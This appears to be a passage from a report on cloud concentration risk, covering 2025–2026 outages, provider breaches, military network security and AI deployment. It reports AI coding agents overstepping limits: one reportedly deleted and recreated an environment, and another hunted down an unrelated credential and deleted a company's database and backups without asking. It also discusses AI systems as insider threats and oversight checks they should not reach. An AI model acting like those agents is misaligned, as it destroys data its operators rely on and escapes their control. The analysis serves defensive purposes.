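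Physical attacks can also defeat spare equipment. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones struck two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks badly impaired two of the three zones in the Emirates region. The distance between zones protects against fires and floods, but much less against an attacker who chooses the targets. AWS advised customers to move their work to other regions, which was easiest for those who already had copies there.

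### The other failures of November 2026

The day after Microsoft's outage began, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted takeoffs nationwide for four to five hours. By nine that evening, airlines had cancelled 7,000 flights and delayed more than 8,000, according to Rose, Kim and Chappell (2026), in *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos*.

Officials blamed the FAA's nationwide ground stop on a network upgrade. *FAA Ground Stop Caused by Communication System Overload* (HeadTopics, 2026) reports that a contractor was replacing old copper lines with fibre, and the work set off over 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, more than the old network could handle. The FAA traced the flood of data to two sites (Halldale Group, *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop*, 2026). People who spoke to CBS News described a network update that led to a reboot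 and a crash (*FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*, 2026). Officials had not yet decided whether the contractor or a faulty router was responsible, but they saw no sign of an attack or a link to Microsoft (Konkel, *Legacy tech issue led to FAA's nationwide ground stop*, 2026). The network that failed was dedicated to air traffic, and no commercial cloud platform contributed to the nationwide failure.

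On 25 November the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, a group of large US operators, referred to recent disruptions that had affected people's communication, payments, travel and businesses (Business News This Week, *Alliance for Critical Infrastructure Adds Six Sector CEOs*). The description fits Microsoft's outage, the FAA's ground stop and an outage at Chase bank, which the news outlet Axios had grouped together, according to 72news.ru (2026). The alliance is not neutral, since the head of Chase's parent company leads it.

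The alliance warned that companies can interrupt services when they hurry to replace old systems and fix weaknesses before AI-assisted attackers find them. Axios likewise reported that attempts to strengthen systems had caused some of the recent failures. If this is right, AI could increase outages without directly causing them. Postponing the upgrades would leave known weaknesses open, so the alliance recommends careful testing and staged rollouts.

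### Compounded dependence

Compounded dependence, as DFRLab calls it, extends to obscure systems inside a provider, such as Google's quota checker and the program that updates AWS's directory. Few customers would have listed either among the things they depended on.

A customer's precautions may not remove this dependence. Netflix paid to spread its traffic over several AWS data centres, but the 2012 storm that took Heroku's websites offline also interrupted Netflix, because AWS's traffic routing had failed across all of them. In 2016 an attack on Dyn, a company that ran part of the domain name system, disrupted cloud services including AWS.

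DFRLab pairs this with "delegated control and visibility", its term for how customers lose control over the systems they rent and insight into how those systems fail. During the Microsoft outage, a hospital could do little except wait. The same was true of a regulator trying to work out which other hospitals were at risk.

The November outage also disrupted tools that an organisation might need in an AI emergency. *Microsoft 365 outage* (Kelly, 2026) reported that customers had trouble reaching Microsoft Defender, which detects and investigates intrusions. Anthropic and OpenAI were among the affected companies. If an AI agent had been misbehaving that day, some of the people responsible for stopping it might have lacked email, security alerts or both. A separate means of communication would be a cheap precaution.

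### Outages that involved AI agents

None of the large outages above began with an AI system, as far as the companies have disclosed. Microsoft ruled out AI as a cause. The FAA had recently begun introducing an AI-enhanced tool for managing air traffic, but the tool's maker denied any connection with the ground stop. AI agents played a part in two smaller cases.

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that an AWS service had failed for 13 hours the previous December after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to it. The agent reportedly decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. The failure affected a tool that shows customers their spending, in one region in mainland China. Amazon denied that AI was at fault. It said that an engineer had given the agent wider permissions than intended and that any tool or manual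 action could have caused the same problem.

Both accounts could be true. The agent may have made a choice that a careful engineer would have avoided, and its permissions let it carry out that choice. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to emphasise the permissions, and the newspaper's sources were anonymous. Shared design seems to have limited the damage here, because the failure stayed within one service in one region.

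The second case involved PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies and rented its servers from a cloud provider called Railway. In April 2026 PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, reported that an AI coding agent had deleted the company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. The agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had been doing routine work in a test environment when its credentials failed. It searched for others and found a token, a kind of password for programs, in an unrelated file. Staff had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also gave permission to delete storage. Railway kept the backups in the same storage volume as the database, so one command deleted both. Railway later recovered the data.

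The model, the permissions and the shared design each contributed to this loss. The model used a credential that nobody had given it for the task and deleted data without asking. A token limited to web addresses would have prevented the deletion. With separate backups under other credentials, the company would still have lost the live database but could have restored its data at once. Network segmentation would probably have helped less in either case, because both agents needed network access to the systems they were changing.

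### The frequency and cost of outages

MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026) reported that Rob Karas, an official at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, compared one week's outages with those of the previous 52 weeks and found them up only "a little bit", although publicity in November 2026 had made outages seem much more common. One week is a short sample, and a count treats a worldwide email failure the same as a small one. The number of outages could therefore stay stable while the worst ones reach further.

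Providers' reports are also selective. AWS commits to publishing a report when a failure has broad and significant effects, such as causing a large share of control-plane requests to fail. Small faults that a partition contained may never be reported. The reports will therefore include many partitions that failed and few that worked, so they cannot be used to calculate how often partitions succeed.

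Estimates of what outages cost often come from companies that sell protection against them and benefit if customers think they need more cover. Commuri's figure of $5.4 billion for the CrowdStrike failure comes from Parametrix, which monitors cloud services and sells insurance against outages. The figure of about $800 million for insured losses comes from Guy Carpenter, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers. Commuri subtracts the second figure from the first and concludes that the affected organisations absorbed the remaining $4.6 billion. That result is unreliable because the two figures cover different sets of losses. Parametrix's estimate covered only the largest US companies and left out Microsoft.

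Commuri cites a Parametrix estimate that the AWS outage of October 2025 cost $500 million to $650 million over about 15 hours, or roughly $33 million to $43 million an hour. Anderson Economic Group, a US economic consultancy, put the Microsoft outage at about $7 billion, or nearly $300 million an hour. The Microsoft outage may have been more expensive because it reached offices in more than 70 countries, but different methods could account for much of the gap. The $7 billion estimate works out to about $16 for each of some 430 million users. Some work was only delayed, because Microsoft's systems queued email and delivered it afterwards. An invoice that could not go out on Thursday might have arrived on Saturday, but a hospital could not recover the hours its operating theatre stood empty.

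## Break-ins at cloud providers and reviews of military systems

Unlike most outages, break-ins involve an opponent who is trying to do harm. The intruders described below were people working for governments, or testers imitating them, so the lessons for AI systems are indirect. But the cases show how much access one credential can give an intruder on a shared platform, and how long it can take anyone to notice.

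### The stolen Microsoft key

When someone signs in to a cloud service, the provider's identity service issues a token, a temporary pass that other services accept in place of a password. The identity service signs each token with a secret key to show that it is genuine. Anyone who steals the key can make tokens for other people's accounts without knowing their passwords.

In May 2023 a hacking group linked to the Chinese government began using forged tokens to read email. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private experts. The hackers entered accounts at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. Their victims included the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department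 alone and had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks.

Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and meant to retire it in March 2021. But it replaced these keys by hand, and it stopped doing so in 2021 after a major outage linked to the manual process, so the old key still worked in 2023. A separate software error let tokens signed with a consumer key open business and government mailboxes too. Together, these failures gave the group access to essentially any Exchange Online mailbox. No barrier would have kept it out of the rest, so the number of victims probably stayed small because the group wanted only particular people's mail.

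The State Department was the first to notice the break-in, when its security staff saw unusual access to its mail on 15 June. The next day, an alert they had written went off several times. The alert relied on a log of mailbox access that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. British victims did not have the log, and British investigators spent two days collecting phones and other devices because Microsoft's first advice suggested that the tokens came from those devices. Microsoft took until 26 June to work out that someone was signing tokens with one of its own keys.

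Microsoft cancelled the key in late June, which shut the group out of every mailbox at once, something no customer could have done. But customers also depended on Microsoft to tell them whether they were victims, and some took its warnings for spam. When the Board reported in March 2024, Microsoft had drawn up 46 possible explanations but still did not know how the group had obtained the key. It had published a probable explanation in September 2023, realised soon afterwards that it had no evidence for it, and left it uncorrected for six months. During that time, customers could not judge whether the original weakness could still be exploited.

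### The Board's conclusions

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate, partly because its rivals had better protection. Where possible, Google records each token it issues, so a forged token matches nothing in its database. AWS derives signing keys that authorise only a specific action. Oracle requires each customer to have its own pair of keys.

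The Board recommended that providers limit each key to a single customer, replace keys automatically and often, and store them in isolated systems. These measures compartmentalise the control plane, which customers cannot do themselves. With a separate key for each customer, the group would have needed 22 keys to enter the 22 organisations. It might still have stolen them all together if Microsoft had kept them in one place, which is why the Board also recommended isolated storage.

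The Board recommended that each provider use one common version of the software that checks tokens. Microsoft's services had used several, which made it harder to apply the same rules everywhere and slowed the repair of the flaw. The 2007 workshop on the US Air Force's desktop computers favoured uniformity for a similar reason, despite the risk of shared errors.

The Board compared Microsoft with other cloud providers. It did not ask whether the State Department would have been safer with its own mail servers, so its criticism of Microsoft is not evidence that organisations should leave the cloud. But it stressed that an attacker who compromises a provider can quickly be in a position to compromise its customers.

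A second intrusion added to the Board's concern. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that a different group, which the US government attributes to Russia's foreign intelligence service, had broken into its senior staff's email. The group also reached some of the company's source code and internal systems. Joyce (2024), a member of the Board, nonetheless credited Microsoft in *Cyber Safety Review Board* with significant efforts to remove old weaknesses after the 2023 break-in.

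### SolarWinds and the trusted update

The US government blames the same Russian service for the SolarWinds compromise of 2020. SolarWinds sold a program called Orion that organisations installed on their own networks to monitor their equipment. The intruders hid code in Orion's updates, which SolarWinds unknowingly signed and sent to customers from March 2020. Up to 18,000 customers installed one of these updates, but the intruders went further at only about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. The security company FireEye discovered the campaign in December while investigating a break-in on its own network.

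Many users ran Orion, which was not a cloud platform, in their own server rooms. They still shared a supplier, and a trusted update could pass through their barriers because they chose to install it. Orion was also a useful place for attackers to hide because administrators had given it wide access to the machines it monitored. An AI agent that manages a company's computers needs similar access for similar reasons.

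Some of the intruders moved from these networks into their victims' Microsoft cloud accounts by stealing the victims' own signing keys. Each key opened only one organisation's accounts, so the intruders had to steal a separate key for each victim, whereas in the 2023 break-in a single key opened every victim's accounts.

Restricting outgoing connections could have stopped the first stage, because the hidden code had to contact the intruders over the Internet before they could use it. In 2021 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) told Senator Ron Wyden that a firewall blocking all outgoing connections from the Orion servers would have neutralised the code. CISA had seen victims with such firewalls suffer no further intrusion. It added that the measure would not stop every kind of attack and that some agencies could not operate under it.

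### A flaw that crossed customer boundaries

In July 2025 the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service. In *One Token to rule them all*, Mollema (2025) reports that he could have used his own test account to act as any user at almost any other organisation, including its most powerful administrators. An attacker could then have created new accounts, read email and files, and taken control of anything the organisation ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The official vulnerability record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.

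Even a careful customer could not have protected itself by changing its settings. An attacker could have read an organisation's directory of users, groups and security policies without leaving a trace in its logs. Changes would usually have left a record, but they would have appeared to come from a legitimate administrator.

An attacker could also have used the flaw to move from customer to customer. Organisations often give guest accounts to outsiders such as consultants, and information about those guests would have helped an attacker enter the guests' own organisations. In terms of the reproduction number, each compromised customer would have led to several others, with a chance of success close to 1 at each. Mollema estimated that an attacker could have gathered, within minutes, what was needed to compromise most of Microsoft's customers. He tested the individual steps only on accounts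 he controlled, so the speed is his projection.

Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July, and Microsoft fixed it worldwide on 17 July. Microsoft found no sign of abuse in its internal records, which outsiders cannot check. In a public notice in September, it told customers they did not need to take any action. SecurityWeek objected that such a notice hid a much greater threat, since a hostile government that found the flaw first could have done immense harm.

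The strongest barrier in this case was probably the one between Microsoft's main cloud and its separate national clouds, which use different signing keys. Mollema thought an attacker was unlikely to have been able to cross from one to the other, but he could not test this because he had no access to a national cloud. He thought the attack probably would have worked between customers inside the same national cloud.

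### Tests of networked weapons

The emails stolen from the State Department in 2023 came from its unclassified system. The US military keeps its more sensitive work on separate networks, but separation from the public Internet has not made its weapons secure.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, described tests of major weapons under development in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018). Testers acting as attackers took control of systems relatively easily and worked largely undetected. One pair gained access to a system in an hour and full control within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Repairs were also slow, and one programme had fixed only one of the 20 weaknesses found in an earlier test.

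Detection failed partly because staff were used to faults. One team repeatedly restarted a system, but its operators did not suspect an attack because the system often crashed anyway. An AI agent's actions could also go unnoticed if its operators were used to unexplained errors.

GAO said the problem arose because weapons increasingly depended on software and connections, and because the Defense Department had been late to prioritize their security. The department had concentrated on protecting its office networks. According to Axios' *Report finds cyber vulnerabilities in U.S. military weapons systems* (2018), GAO's auditors thought the military probably had a whole generation of weapons designed without enough thought about cyberattacks.

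A weapon with no direct Internet connection may still exchange data with other military systems, and an intruder in one of those systems could reach it. Officials told GAO that putting weapons on the same networks as less protected systems exposed them to this danger. Lygaas, a journalist writing for CyberScoop, highlighted one weapon in the tests whose outer barrier kept out unauthorised remote users but did not stop insiders.

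These results probably understate the number of weaknesses, because the military had not tested every system and its tests were limited. A real enemy may also find the weaknesses harder to exploit than the testers did. Some programme officials considered the tests unrealistic, and testers sometimes began with access that an outsider would first have to obtain. In a 2021 follow-up, GAO found that the department had increased its testing and improved its guidance, but that some of the weapons contracts GAO examined had contained no cybersecurity requirements when awarded.

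### Nuclear command systems

The United States has kept its nuclear command systems off outside networks for decades. A 2016 GAO report described one that still used eight-inch floppy disks on a 1970s computer. The Air Force replaced the disks by 2019. Officers defended the old equipment by arguing that an intruder cannot reach a computer with no Internet address.

Isolation from outsiders did not prevent common-mode failures inside these systems. In October 2010, a launch centre in Wyoming lost normal contact with 50 nuclear missiles for nearly an hour. The Air Force traced the fault to a badly fitted circuit card and found no sign of an attack. It said it could still have controlled the missiles from an aircraft. This backup used different equipment, so it limited the effect of the failure, which the air gap could not do.

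Old equipment also becomes harder to maintain as suppliers stop making parts and experienced technicians retire. The Air Force is therefore replacing its land-based missiles and their launch centres under its Sentinel programme, and the Defense Department is modernising the wider communications system. The new equipment will contain much more software, which will help engineers find faults but also give intruders more errors to exploit. Senior officers have said that nuclear command will share some elements with the networks that connect conventional forces, and each shared element could become a route between the two.

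Military systems can be modernised without connecting them to the Internet or automating control of weapons. In 2024 the US and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment still allows AI to be used in earlier stages, such as sorting warning data. An error there could mislead the people who make the decision, even if the AI system could not launch weapons itself.

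### AI on classified networks

Frontier AI models, the most capable available, already run on some classified US networks. The Defense Department uses commercial frontier models in both classified and unclassified systems, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The classified uses include Maven Smart System, Palantir's military data-analysis platform.

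In May 2026 the War Department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and AWS, to put their AI on more of its classified networks. The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* covers two security levels, Impact Level 6 for information classified up to secret and Impact Level 7 for more sensitive material. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) noted that it was unclear how the department would use the new tools.

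Most of the military's AI users work at a lower classification level. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) reports that GenAI.mil, the department's general AI service, had 1.7 million users by September 2026, about half a million of whom used it almost daily. The versions of ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil are approved only for unclassified information, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*. James Mazol, a senior research official, told a conference that the department planned to spread frontier models further, to its secret and top-secret networks and to special access programmes, which restrict information to a short list of people. He gave no completion date.

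These networks are separate from the Internet, and providers can serve them from air-gapped versions of their clouds. A model on a secret network can therefore run without any connection to the public service of the same name. OpenAI says that its contract for classified work allows its models to run only in the cloud, not on equipment in the field. It also says that its safety systems stay in place and that OpenAI staff with security clearances remain involved.

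Separation from the Internet does not remove dependence on a supplier. The department had relied on Anthropic's models in its classified systems until the two fell out over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the department moved to bar the company as a supply-chain risk. An official, Emil Michael, told Vincent that by September the department had moved about 90 per cent of the classified work to other models and expected to finish that month. He called the earlier reliance on one model a mistake. The episode gives a rough idea of how long it can take to replace a model when nobody treats it as an emergency. The department could presumably switch off a harmful model much faster than it could replace one, but some of the work that used the model would stop.

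It is harder to tell how much agents do on these networks. The War Department counted hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil in its first five months, but one official complained to Vincent in September that he could not build agents there or connect the service to his inbox. The department's count may include many assistants that answer questions under set instructions and cannot act on other computers.

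Army Cyber Command's AI agents are a more relevant example. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that the command is assigning agents to help secure, defend and attack networks, and that people check all of their work for now. The agents started in a closed test environment and have since begun operating on the Army's part of the Defense Department's network. That network has classified and unclassified parts, so this does not show that the agents operate on classified systems.

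The command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said that the command limited each agent's permissions, as it would a new human operator's, and that none had yet strayed. The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* also reports that he plans to loosen the restrictions in steps. His assurance is encouraging, but he is in charge of the programme, and people still check the agents' work.

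### From human spies to AI systems

A trusted insider can steal data from an isolated network. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied hundreds of thousands of classified documents and gave them to WikiLeaks. They included about 250,000 State Department cables, most of which had nothing to do with her work. The government had made the cables widely available on its secret network after the September 11 attacks so that agencies could share warnings. After the leak, the State Department cut that network's access to its cable database.

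An AI system with Manning's account could have opened the same files, because the network checked only the account's permissions. Compartmentalisation would have limited what the AI could read, but the air gap would not have.

Manning copied the files to discs and carried them away, but an AI system would need a person to carry its output or an approved connection for moving data between networks. Isolation should therefore limit theft by an AI system more than theft by a human insider. It would protect less against sabotage, since a system with permission to edit supply records could falsify them without sending anything outside the network.

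AI could also help people extract more information from stolen or misused access. At one minute each, the 60,000 State Department emails would take one person about 25 working weeks to read. A model could go through them in hours and pick out the useful ones. It might also find secrets that no single document contains. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom imagines a system with permission to read maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment records and deployment plans, which it could combine to identify the units least ready to fight. Lee sells security products, but his hypothetical example shows why permissions that look safe individually may be dangerous in combination.

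A foreign service also has to recruit human agents one by one, but thousands of staff may use copies of the same model. If training left that model with a harmful tendency, every copy might share it.

Human espionage offers little guidance on whether an AI system would misuse its access in the first place. Spies act for money, out of conviction or under pressure, and none of these motives has an obvious equivalent in a model. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database, for example, appears to have been trying to finish its work.

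Defenders can also test an AI system thousands of times before giving it access, record everything it does, and withdraw its tools at any moment, options they don't have with a person. These checks need to be inaccessible to the system. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow on and off for more than 20 years, used his ordinary access to search the bureau's case files for signs that investigators suspected him.

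## Comparisons that favour centralised cloud services

Customers can run Microsoft's Exchange email software and SharePoint document software on their own servers or rent versions that Microsoft runs. For each product, a large wave of attacks hit the self-run version but did not affect the rented one, which is some of the best evidence for moving to a central provider.

### Exchange in 2021 and SharePoint in 2025

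On 2 March 2021, Microsoft released urgent patches for ProxyLogon, a set of flaws in on-premises Exchange servers. Hacking groups linked to the Chinese state were already exploiting the flaws, and criminal gangs soon did too. Microsoft's *Protecting on-premises Exchange Servers against recent attacks* (2021) stated that its cloud service, Exchange Online, was not vulnerable. ITPro's *‘Hundreds of thousands’ of victims in Microsoft Exchange Server attacks* reported more than 30,000 victims in the United States, including small businesses and town governments, and possibly hundreds of thousands worldwide.

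Each owner had to install the patch. About 400,000 servers needed it on 2 March, more than 100,000 still lacked it a week later, and about 30,000 lacked it after three weeks, according to Vumetric's *Microsoft* (2021). Owners installed it unusually quickly. After an earlier Exchange flaw, they had patched barely 39 per cent of servers in eight months, according to The Record's *Microsoft*.

Installing the fix did not remove web shells, small programs that earlier intruders had left behind so they could return. In April a US court allowed the FBI to delete web shells from hundreds of private servers whose owners had not done so. Many owners then fell behind on updates again. In October the security company Rapid7 (2021) scanned 222,145 servers running affected versions of Exchange and found that almost a third, about 70,000, might still be open to a later attack called ProxyShell.

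The SharePoint attacks began with a flaw that a researcher demonstrated at a hacking contest in Berlin in May 2025. Microsoft released patches on 8 July, as Sophos' *SharePoint ToolShell vulnerabilities being exploited in the wild* reports, but they were incomplete, and attackers bypassed them. The cloud version was again unaffected, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Microsoft Fix Targets Attacks on SharePoint Zero-Day* (2025).

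Eye Security, the Dutch company that discovered the attacks, checked 27,000 SharePoint servers between 18 and 23 July and found 396 compromised systems at at least 145 organisations in 41 countries (Infosecurity Magazine, *US Tops Hit List as 396 SharePoint Systems Compromised Globally*). The victims included the US Department of Homeland Security and the National Nuclear Security Administration (Barry, 2025, *SharePoint ToolShell Attack Triggers Urgent Need to Rethink On-Prem Defense*). Microsoft's first emergency patches covered two versions of SharePoint, but users of the 2016 version had to wait (Windows Central, *We're witnessing an urgent and active threat*).

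These customers ran their own servers but still depended on Microsoft, because only Microsoft could correct the software. Its incomplete first fix left all of them exposed at once. The attackers also stole cryptographic keys from the servers, so owners had to replace the keys as well as install the update. But a key stolen from one organisation's SharePoint servers did not give access to another's, unlike the Microsoft key that intruders used in 2023, which worked across organisations.

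Far fewer organisations were breached through Microsoft's hosted email service than through self-run Exchange servers. In 2021, attackers entered tens of thousands of organisations through self-run servers. In 2023, attackers with a stolen key entered only 22 through the hosted service, although the key could have given them access to far more.

Neither campaign shows how fast a provider can repair a flaw, because the rented versions did not need repair. Microsoft fixed the Entra ID flaw for all its customers in three days, which is better evidence of repair speed. Many organisations also used rented and self-run versions together. In *Multiple Security Updates Released for Exchange Server* (2021), Microsoft told them to update any Exchange server they still had, even one kept only for management. An organisation that moves its mail to the cloud but leaves the old server running keeps much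 of the old risk.

### Insurance claims

Two campaigns cannot show how often self-run systems fail. Insurers have broader records because they collect claims from all their customers. At-Bay is a US insurer with close to 40,000 business customers. Its *Performance of email security slips as email-related cyber incidents increase 30%* (2025) covers more than 100,000 policy years between 2021 and early 2025, where a policy year is one customer insured for one year.

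Virtual private networks (VPNs) let staff reach an office network from outside. At-Bay found that companies that ran their own VPN equipment were nearly four times as likely as companies with a cloud-based VPN or no VPN to suffer a ransomware attack, in which criminals typically encrypt files and demand payment. At-Bay's *6 Key Findings from the 2025 InsurSec Rankings Report* recommends cloud-based access partly because the provider installs updates for every customer.

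A second insurer, Coalition, found a similar pattern in its 2023 claims. Businesses with a certain type of Cisco firewall exposed to the Internet were almost five times as likely to have a claim, and those with exposed Fortinet devices were twice as likely, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Email is where most cyber insurance claims originate* (2024).

Self-run equipment can also be a monoculture. In At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026), a third of the previous year's ransomware claims began with devices from one manufacturer, SonicWall. A criminal group called Akira searched for companies with these devices and attacked them whatever their size, often encrypting files within hours or even minutes of entry. The victims had separate networks and administrators, but they all relied on the same manufacturer's devices to control entry to their networks.

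At-Bay's fourfold ratio probably overstates what a company would gain by moving to a cloud-based VPN. The comparison group includes companies with no VPN, some of which may have no remote access for an attacker to use. Company size could also explain much of the difference if larger companies are more likely to run their own VPN equipment. In 2024, At-Bay's customers with revenue above $100 million made ransomware claims about five and a half times as often as those with less than $25 million. At-Bay's summary mentions no adjustment for size.

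The ratio for Cisco and Citrix equipment also changed between editions, from 11 in At-Bay's report on 2023 to 6.8 in its report on 2024, although the second figure is relative only to companies without a detectable VPN.

For email, At-Bay's *Ranking Email Security Solutions* reports significantly fewer incidents among companies using cloud-based services than among those running their own mail servers. But the cloud services differed greatly. Mohave County's *Email-driven cyber claims rose nearly 25% in 2023*, a reposted trade article, says that users of self-run Exchange had 55 per cent more incidents than average, while users of Google's service had 54 per cent fewer claims. It adds that Google's users had a third as many claims as users of Microsoft 365. If all three figures refer to the same average, Microsoft 365 was at about 1.4 times that average, much closer to self-run Exchange at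 1.55 than to Google at 0.46. The choice of provider may therefore have mattered more than the choice between cloud and self-run mail.

Google's lead has since narrowed. In 2024 its users' claims were 29 per cent below average and Microsoft 365 users' claims were 13 per cent above, and both groups made more claims than the year before. At-Bay links much of the rise to fraudulent messages about invoices and payments. These messages contain no malicious link or attachment, so a provider's quick updates do little to stop them.

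Insurers have good reason to measure risk accurately, because they lose money if they misprice it. But At-Bay also sells the round-the-clock monitoring that its reports recommend, and Google hosts the At-Bay email study that ranks Google first. Coalition's *It's Time to Say Goodbye to On-Premises Microsoft Exchange* gives customers a reason to move that does not depend on claims data. Microsoft ended support for Exchange 2016 and 2019 in October 2025, and servers without security updates become more dangerous as people find new flaws.

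### Differences between cloud users and other organisations

Organisations choose whether to move to the cloud, so those that move may already be safer or less safe than those that don't. Suppose that well-run organisations have a 2 per cent chance of a break-in each year and badly run ones an 8 per cent chance, whatever systems they use. If 80 per cent of cloud users are well run but only 30 per cent of other organisations are, the average risk is 3.2 per cent for cloud users and 6.2 per cent for the rest. The cloud would appear to nearly halve the risk even though it had no effect.

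Comparisons can also be biased against cloud services. In *More Cloudy, Less Chance of Data Breach?*, CyberCube, a firm that models cyber risk, compared cloud use among 5,409 companies with different records of data breaches up to June 2020. Companies with no recent breach used 7.1 cloud services on average, those with a first breach in the past year used 12.3, and those with repeated breaches used 31.6. The sampling took account of revenue, but companies with many cloud services may still have more data worth stealing, more staff who can make mistakes, or better systems for noticing a theft. CyberCube declined to conclude that cloud services caused the breaches.

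Studies of similar organisations reduce the problem somewhat. *Security Breaches in the U.S. Federal Government* (Pang and Tanriverdi, 2017) used official records of security incidents at US federal agencies from 2012 to 2015. Agencies that moved old systems to the cloud had fewer incidents, as did agencies that spent a larger share of their technology budget on new development. Each extra percentage point of that share was associated with about 5 per cent fewer incidents, or 5.6 per cent in the later journal version, *Strategic roles of IT modernization and cloud migration in reducing cybersecurity risks* (2022).

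A well-managed agency might both modernise its computers and prevent break-ins, so some of the benefit may come from good management. These agencies were also moving from old systems, and replacing a 30-year-old system with a modern self-run one might bring much of the same improvement. Staff may also neglect a new cloud service's security at first while they are busy getting it to work.

Pang and Tanriverdi also found some evidence against centralisation. Agencies had fewer incidents if they were spread across many places rather than concentrated in one, or if their functions were varied rather than uniform. Pang and Tanriverdi suggest that concentrated information gives attackers more for their effort. This finding is about how agencies were organised, not whether they used a cloud platform, but the same reasoning would apply to a shared platform.

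The Exchange and SharePoint cases avoid much of the selection problem. In March 2021, even a well-run organisation with its own Exchange server was vulnerable to ProxyLogon, at least until it installed the patch, while a badly run one that rented Exchange Online was safe. Selection may still have affected how much harm followed, because Microsoft said that mostly small and medium-sized businesses used the type of server under attack, and they may have been slower than large companies to notice intruders.

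### Ukraine and South Korea

Ukraine's experience shows how much depends on where a government keeps copies of its data. Ukrainian law had required the government to keep its data on servers inside the country. In February 2022, a week before Russia's full-scale invasion, parliament changed the law to allow public clouds. AWS sent suitcase-sized storage devices into the country through Poland, and officials filled them with government records. By the end of the year, AWS said it had helped move about 10 petabytes (10,000 terabytes) of data from ministries, universities and companies. Microsoft also moved government systems to its data centres elsewhere in Europe.

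According to Microsoft, an early Russian missile strike targeted a government data centre, and Russian hackers attacked networks inside Ukraine with software that erases data. The government kept its main digital services running. The main sources for the transfer's success are AWS and Microsoft, which benefit from the publicity, but Ukraine probably could not have built and filled its own foreign data centres in a few weeks.

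A country with more time could do what Estonia does, which is to keep copies of essential records on government-owned servers in Luxembourg, under an agreement that gives them protections similar to an embassy's. The safety of foreign commercial clouds also depends on where their data centres are, as the drone strikes on AWS data centres in the Gulf showed in 2026. Ukraine depended on companies that wanted to help and charged little or nothing at first. A government on worse terms with the providers might not get the same help.

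South Korea had centralised its systems too, but in state-run data centres. On 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery that workers were preparing to move caught fire at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon. The fire and the precautionary shutdown that followed stopped 709 government systems (officials initially counted 647), including postal banking and online identity services. Engineers had still not restored all of them a month later.

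One system, G-Drive, stored civil servants' working files and had no copy elsewhere. The fire destroyed 858 terabytes of data belonging to about 125,000 officials. The Ministry of Personnel Management was affected most because it had required its staff to keep their work there. The government said G-Drive was too large to back up, but it held less than a tenth of the data that AWS said it had moved out of Ukraine during the war.

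A large commercial provider lets customers add a distant copy of their data quickly and cheaply, while South Korea would have needed space and equipment at a second state centre to do the same for G-Drive. Moving to such a provider would not have been enough to save G-Drive if its only copy had still been kept in one data centre. Isolation from other networks would not have helped, because the fire reached the storage directly.

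### Central control over AI systems

A company that hosts an AI model can see how customers use it, close an account and change the model for everyone. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, and it linked the group to the Chinese state. Over the next ten days Anthropic closed the group's accounts as it found them and warned victims. If the group had run the model on its own machines, Anthropic could not have cut off its access by closing accounts.

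Central control is also useful when nobody intends an attack. Suppose 1,000 companies use a model, and a new version begins deleting files it should leave alone. A host can return them all to the previous version in one operation. If each company had installed its own copy, 1,000 administrators would have to make the change, and judging by the Exchange figures, some would probably take weeks. The cloud provider can also withdraw an agent's credentials or stop the machines it runs on, even if the model comes from another company.

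Large providers may also learn about software flaws sooner. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an unusual ability to find such flaws. The first partners included AWS, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used free software. Anthropic also gave access to about 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It wanted these organisations to fix flaws in their software before attackers had comparable models.

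A provider gains most from this when the flaw is in software that only the provider runs. It can fix the flaw quietly, and attackers may never learn that it existed. When customers install the software themselves, attackers can also get the patch, compare it with the old version and work out what the flaw was. Customers then have to update before attackers exploit it. If AI models shorten the time attackers need, the 30,000 Exchange servers that were still unpatched after three weeks would be in more danger today.

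Project Glasswing also helps people who run their own systems, since many of them use software from Microsoft or the Linux Foundation. The makers of smaller products, such as a booking system for clinics, may have had to wait for similar tools. The project's benefit is hard to measure because there is no incident to count when engineers fix a flaw before anyone exploits it.

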